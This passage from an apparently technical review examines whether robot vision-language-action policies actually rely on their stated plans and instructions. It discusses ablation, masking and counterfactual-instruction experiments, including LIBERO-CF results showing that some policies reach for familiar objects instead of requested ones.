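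Even when cutting the text changes the action, we don't know which words mattered. Part of the text is a movement command, and the arm could follow "move forward" without depending on the reason for moving forward. Text that stops halfway is also an unusual input, and that alone might change the action, whatever words are missing. Replacing the missing part with irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful control. Finally, this test compares movements rather than choices of object, as did D'urso and colleagues when they measured drift.

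Reusing text can also make the stated reason out of date, because in the version that does not wait, the robot may act on a new image while its text still describes an earlier one. If someone has just taken the box away, the text could briefly give the box as the reason for a movement the robot chose after seeing a clear table.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses mismatches between a robot's stated plan and the physical outcome of its actions. In one example, the robot correctly states that the next step is to pick up the soup, but its arm picks up the cream cheese. On tasks like those in training, the policy's stated plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

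Their solution checks possible movements at run time:

1. The policy generates a plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It produces ten different sequences of movements for that plan.
3. A simulator predicts the result of each.
4. GPT-4o compares an image of each predicted result with the plan.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

This method succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. When the camera position and background changed, it succeeded in 45% of trials, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method. Wu and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation, where a copy of the environment can predict results almost perfectly. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the scene.

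The check makes the stated plan a better guide to what the robot will do, but it doesn't show that the policy used the plan. Suppose a policy ignores its text and reaches for each mug half the time. If the plan is to pick up the red mug, the probability that at least one of ten candidate sequences does so is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The robot would almost always match its stated plan even though the plan had no influence on the candidates. The plan does influence which candidate GPT-4o selects for the robot to carry out, so changing it to "pick up the blue mug" would change the robot's choice. The check doesn't test why the policy planned to take the red mug.

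Blocking the text inside the network can also mislead. Shi and colleagues tested π0.5 on one group of LIBERO tasks that differ mainly in their instructions. When they prevented the part of the network that computes actions from accessing any text, success was 96.5%, compared with 96.0% normally. When they instead blocked the exchange between words and image at an earlier stage, success fell to 11.5%. The instruction had apparently already influenced how the network represented the image. A test of a stated reason could likewise miss the reason's influence if it blocked only one of the routes from the text to the action.

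### Depending on an object and preferring it

The masking experiments by Shi and colleagues cover three related policies in detail. With the background colour as the mask, average success on LIBERO was:

| Hidden region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 70% | 96% |
| Target object | 10% | 22% | 36% |
| Gripper | 34% | 17% | 93% |
| Whole robot | 30% | 0% | 78% |

All three policies depend heavily on seeing the object they are supposed to pick up, so in most cases they are not just replaying a memorized movement. This dependence does not explain why a policy prefers one object to another. If the tester hides the red mug, the robot will fail whether it chose that mug for being red, free or nearest. OpenVLA also fails completely when its own arm is hidden, although the arm is not a reason for choosing an object.

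To test the stated reason, the tester would have to hide the box and record which mug the robot takes. Success rates don't show which mug the robot chose, because it can fail by choosing the wrong mug or by choosing the right one and missing it.

Success after masking is also hard to interpret. On one group of tasks, X-VLA, a fourth policy, succeeded in 98.6% of trials normally and 94.2% when the target object was hidden. It may have inferred the object's position from the rest of the scene. On longer tasks, hiding the object reduced its success from 96.0% to 46.4%, so the same policy can seem to depend on seeing the object in one set of tasks and hardly at all in another.

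Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, recorded which object the robot touched, which is closer to what a test of preference requires. They kept the layouts of the LIBERO scenes and gave new instructions that were possible in each scene but had little or no training data there. For example, a robot that had always learned to pick up one object in a scene now had to pick up another. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 such tasks:

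| Policy | Touched the requested object | Touched the familiar object | Completed the requested task | Completed the familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

(The gripper can touch both objects in one trial.)

These policies gave no reasons for their choices, but the results bear on the most obvious reason a robot could give, "I picked it up because you asked me to". OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, which is consistent with that explanation, but it also succeeds 69.1% of the time with no instruction at all. When the instruction names another object, it usually goes for the familiar one. The request therefore determined its choices much less than the 97.1% success rate suggests. Testing only the trained instructions would have missed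 this, because they always requested the familiar object.

Fang and colleagues also removed the familiar object from 15 of these tasks. This is the closest of the manipulation experiments to taking away the box. On average across the three policies, the robot then touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and succeeded in 40.0%, up from 20.0%. The familiar object had been drawing the robot away from the one in the instruction.

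The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of reasons. With the familiar object gone, the robot may touch the requested object more often simply because it has fewer objects to choose from. The experiment also had no control in which a different object was removed, so part of the improvement could come from a less cluttered table. Even without these problems, the experiment would not show whether the familiar object was attractive because of its appearance, its position, or its combination with that particular scene.

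Tests on a real arm suggest that an object's position alone can bias a robot's choice. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical white cups, and one demonstration for each of the other two. When they asked for the left or right cup, the robot touched the correct one in only 20% of trials for the left cup and 30% for the right. Because the cups were identical, appearance can't explain the preference. The exact percentages are uncertain, since each instruction was tested in only ten trials.

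To make policies follow instructions more closely, they compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω = 1 gives the policy's ordinary action. For π0.5, ω was 1.5, and in the better version a separate policy trained without instructions supplied the second action. The robot then touched the requested object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%.

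The term in brackets also measures how far the instruction moves the action while the image stays the same. A tester could apply the same subtraction to a stated reason by computing the action with and without the sentence about the box. A difference close to zero would mean that the sentence hardly affected the movement. If the difference were large, the tester would still need to run the reworded sentence as a control and check whether the hand had changed direction towards the other mug.
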